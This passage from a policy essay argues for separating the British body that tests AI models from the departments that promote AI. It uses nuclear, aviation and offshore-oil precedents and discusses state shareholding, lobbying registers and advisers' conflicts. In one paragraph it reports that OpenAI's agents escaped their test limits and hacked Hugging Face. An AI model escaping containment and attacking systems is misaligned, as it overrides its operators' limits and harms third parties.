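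The split didn't change attitudes quickly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the NRC still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC became much stricter after the accident, and many of its critics now complain that an agency with no responsibility for energy supply has too little reason to approve a reactor. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. But the NRC isn't solely to blame for the industry's decline, because utilities had begun cancelling reactors before 1979 as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

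The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had a legal duty to promote the industry it regulated. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and in October Congress removed the duty. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not expect the FAA to change its organisation or functions. They mainly wanted to address the public perception of a conflict.

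Fatal accidents on American airlines became much rarer over the following decade, but better equipment, training and data-sharing explain at least part of the decline. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found that the FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour. The FAA no longer had a duty to promote aviation, but it still depended on Boeing for expertise.

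The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments, and inspected the companies' rigs. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff in the agency's royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies and socialised improperly with their employees. Two years later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. By October 2011 the department had split the agency into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2016 that the safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

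These cases suggest that a split removes one motive for leniency but does not give the new regulator staff or money, or end its reliance on the industry's expertise. They also support acting early, since in two of the three the government acted only after a disaster. The comparison with AI is imperfect. Baroness Alexander pointed out in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026) that government laboratories developed early nuclear technology, while private companies are developing AI. The British state therefore has less of its own work to defend than the Atomic Energy Commission did, at least until it buys large stakes in AI companies.

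### How Britain came to have no frontier AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but listed no bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he planned to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give AISI more independence from ministers. Ministers then reportedly delayed the bill, partly to stay close to the Trump administration, and discussed a broader one that would also cover copyright. Keir Starmer left office in July 2026 without introducing either bill.

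Throughout this period, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promoted AI and ran AISI, and from April 2026 it also ran the Sovereign AI Fund. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT within days of becoming prime minister, merging most of it with the Department for Business and Trade and returning digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). According to Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026), AISI went to a new unit in Number 10, while the enlarged business department took on AI adoption and frontier technologies. The Fund appears to have gone to the business department too.

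The government thus separated the main body that tests AI models from the main department that promotes AI companies, although this does not seem to have been the purpose. Ministers said they wanted to spread technology policy across government. Ball worries that they have spread it so thinly that nobody is in charge.

The separation is also incomplete. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. The centre of government also promotes AI itself, through a taskforce on using AI in government that the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced in July. No law establishes AISI, so a prime minister could move it again, change its priorities or close it without a vote in Parliament.

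Pressure for a law grew after the summer, when AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan told MPs that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported incidents. Because AISI is the government's own testing body, its inclusion shows that government testers also need someone else to check their containment.

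In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", but argued that laws achieve little unless the state can enforce them. His example was the factory inspectorate, created in 1833 because nobody had enforced the earlier laws against child labour. This example supports the case for legislation, because the four inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no legal right of entry.

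### The ten gaps and the case for a separate regulator

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department, published its own case for a law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The table's suggestions about who might fill each gap are illustrative and do not come from the committee.

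| Gap | Who could fill it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers and Parliament, with AISI's advice |
| No legal power to get access to models | AISI, if Parliament grants the power |
| No independent verification of safety claims | AISI or approved testing firms |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | A regulator |
| No required safety evidence before release | A regulator |
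| No compulsory incident reporting | A regulator |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A regulator, with appeal to a court |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | A regulator |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Courts, under a new law |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employment tribunals, under a new law |

Closing half of the gaps requires a body that can give orders. The committee states that AISI "is not a regulator". It argues that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

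AISI's access seems to have improved. In May 2024, a Commons committee was concerned by suggestions that AISI could not test some developers' models before release, according to Wired-Gov. Two years later, a minister told MPs that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, according to Westminster Brief. But "engaged" is vague, and companies that cooperate voluntarily can stop doing so.

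The Tony Blair Institute argues, with good reason, that AISI should stay a technical body. Developers may show AISI less if any finding could lead to a fine, and AISI would find it harder to recruit researchers if the job were largely enforcement. The committee also wants to protect AISI's voluntary cooperation and access to talent, while leaving decisions about acceptable risk to a government accountable to Parliament. A separate regulator that relies on AISI's evidence would fit these aims well. But keeping AISI purely technical leaves Britain without a frontier regulator unless another body receives the powers.

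American aviation shows how the division could work. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence, but the power to fine an airline or ground an aircraft belongs to the FAA. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s, partly because its investigators sometimes have to criticise the regulator. Parliament could similarly give AISI the right to test models but not the power to punish their developers.

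Who holds the enforcement powers also matters. The October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers demand tests from developers. That is quicker than setting up a regulator, but it leaves enforcement to people who also promote the industry. The business secretary, whose department wants investment from AI companies, has already argued against a testing law.

Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants a much broader body to oversee the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), criticises the lack of coordination among the many regulators that deal with some AI harms. The new body could cover thousands of start-ups that a frontier regulator would never deal with, so the fixed-cost problem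 would return. But the committee also objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources. Moving that liability back to the developers would help most British AI firms.

Burnham has adopted some of these ideas as principles. On 30 November he published a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that AISI sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne,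 2026), a partial transcript, the prime minister suggests that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. He did not commit to a law, and *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that "principles are not laws".

### The case for keeping promotion and safety together

The best argument for having one ministry both promote and regulate AI comes from critics of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A regulator gets blamed for an accident but rarely for a useful product that never appears, so a body responsible only for safety will tend to be too cautious. A minister responsible for both has to weigh the harm a faulty model might do in a hospital against the benefit patients would get from a good one.

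There are also few people who can evaluate a frontier model, and a government that divides them between separate bodies for promotion, testing and regulation may leave each with too few. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness presented AISI's technical work, quick action against harms and the AI Growth Lab's flexible rules as parts of a single policy for building trust. If officials who understand a risk work near those who fund companies, they can also warn the funders before any money is paid out.

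Reorganising also costs money and can delay work. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, has estimated that a new department costs about £15 million in its first year and up to £34 million more in lost productivity. One consultant told Ball in July that he had given up on getting any work done with the government before September or October.

These are good reasons to avoid more upheaval in Whitehall, but the body that promotes AI need not also make enforcement decisions. Experts can move between bodies on secondment, and Parliament can tell a regulator to consider a product's benefits as well as its risks. Ministers would still set overall policy, and the new cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham chairs, is a sensible place to do so because its remit covers both opportunities and safety. Cabinet committees meet in private, but with a separate regulator, ministers who wanted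 a lighter rule would have to change it openly instead of quietly asking their own officials to hold off on enforcement.

### The state as a shareholder

When a state owns shares in an AI company it regulates, its conflict of interest can be measured in money. If the regulator stops a release, the treasury loses roughly the state's share of the company multiplied by the fall in the company's value. If the order reduces that value by a fifth, for example, the state's stake also loses about a fifth of its value.

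1% of a $1 billion company: 0.01 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $2 million

50% of a $500 billion company: 0.5 × 0.2 × $500 billion = $50 billion

Britain's stakes are close to the first case. Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 proposal for half-ownership of the large American AI companies resembles the second, and South Korea's planned investment falls in between. The Trump administration has reportedly discussed taking a cut of profits with developers, which would create much the same incentive as owning shares.

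Public ownership would let a government with half the votes order a company to test more without waiting for legislation, but experience with other public bodies is not encouraging. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by Konisky and Teodoro, compared publicly and privately owned American facilities covered by the same clean-air and drinking-water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to receive a penalty. Many of them were local utilities, which can't easily raise prices or go out of business, so an AI company that also has private shareholders might behave differently.

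An independent regulator can punish a company the state owns. In 2013 Britain's Financial Services Authority fined the Royal Bank of Scotland £87.5 million for manipulating a benchmark interest rate, when taxpayers owned about four-fifths of the bank. It had fined Barclays less and the Swiss bank UBS more over the same scandal, and the state owned neither. A separate company managed the government's shares, and the regulator did not report to it. Any state that buys shares in AI developers should copy that arrangement. It should also publish its holdings and any contact about enforcement between the regulator and the company managing its shares.

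### Registers and published submissions

Separating promotion from regulation won't help much if both institutions hear from the same companies. A register like Ireland's would include most of the business contacts that British records miss. Since 2015, organisations that lobby Irish ministers, senior officials or special advisers have had to file returns three times a year, stating whom they contacted, about what, and what result they wanted. The returns cover calls and messages as well as meetings. Most employers with ten or fewer staff are exempt.

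There is little evidence that such registers change policy, but they let journalists and rival groups see whom officials have heard from while there is still time to respond. The main drawback is paperwork, from which the smallest firms are exempt.

A register should also cover AISI, since the published meeting records leave out most of its contact with developers. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", according to SCL. Burges Salmon reports that the committee recommended better governance and transparency in DSIT and AISI to guard against it. AISI could publish a list of the models it has tested, its agreements with developers and any staff seconded from them without revealing any vulnerabilities.

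Publishing what companies ask for costs even less. American agencies post comments on draft rules online and have to respond to the significant ones, so a start-up can read a large competitor's argument and answer it. But publication does not make participation equal. In Yackee and Yackee's study of American rules, businesses still seemed to have more influence than other groups. Inviting comments online can also attract fake ones. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fake, and AI has since made such comments easier to write. Officials can limit the damage by judging the evidence in comments instead of counting them, though staff still have to read them all.

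### Paid participation and separate hearings

Public-interest groups often miss consultations because they can't spare the staff. California's utility regulator has dealt with this since the 1980s by making utilities reimburse groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. The payments are some evidence that the groups' arguments are useful, although the regulator itself judges whether a contribution was substantial. The utilities pass the cost on to their customers, and a group has to do the work before it knows whether it will be paid.

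The EU gives advance funding to consumer, environmental and trade-union organisations, and to a body that represents small firms, so that they can help write technical standards. This matters a great deal for AI because standards will determine much of what the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems mean in practice. Nobody seems to have measured how much the funded groups change the standards. A British scheme with £1 million a year could pay for about 12 specialists at £80,000 each. That is small compared with any one large company's lobbying budget, but it might double the number of people doing this work full-time outside industry.

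Officials should consult small firms separately, because large companies' witnesses will usually be better prepared. Under a 1996 American law, three federal agencies must consult small businesses before proposing rules that would significantly affect many of them. A panel of officials hears from the firms and reports within 60 days. Agencies have often changed their proposals in response, though this does not show that the rules improved. Trade associations can influence which firms take part, so officials should choose some of the firms at random.

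British committees have already shown the value of hearing witnesses separately. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how, in October, MPs heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and officials. Committees could add a panel of start-ups in an afternoon. The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists a September session in the Lords at which the Startup Coalition, a trade body, appeared beside the Tony Blair Institute. A trade body is a reasonable place to begin, but three founders who pay for compliance themselves would probably give more precise answers about its cost.

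### Advisers' interests and in-house experts

Governments also get advice from people who work, or will soon work, for the companies concerned. In the House of Commons letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing the public research funder ARIA after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made. A conflict is not evidence of misconduct. Clifford could withdraw from some decisions, but so much of what ARIA funds involves AI that he might have to withdraw from a large share.

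Canada's stricter rule bans ministers, their staff and senior officials from lobbying the federal government for five years after they leave. Such bans make it harder for former officials to sell their connections, but they may deter specialists from joining the government. Evidence on advisers who keep outside interests is mixed. A 2006 study of drug-advisory meetings at the US Food and Drug Administration found that excluding members with financial conflicts would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting. It may therefore be enough for one member of a large panel to disclose conflicts and withdraw from the discussions they affect. A chair, or a minister's only AI adviser, has more influence and should face a stricter rule.

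The most expensive remedy is to employ people who can check a company's technical claims. AISI already does this, and the October Budget gave it another £120 million. The banking study gives some indirect support for this remedy, since state supervisors seemed to be more lenient partly because they had limited resources. Technical staff can tell a minister whether a test takes a month or the developer would just prefer not to run it. They are also the people AI companies most want to hire, so the government has to pay them well and restrict which companies they can lobby for after they leave.

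Their advice is more useful when others can see it. AISI's November letter reached the public because Burnham asked for it to be published. A legal duty to publish AISI's main risk assessments, with redactions for security, would cost very little, and publication would not depend on whether the prime minister liked the conclusions.
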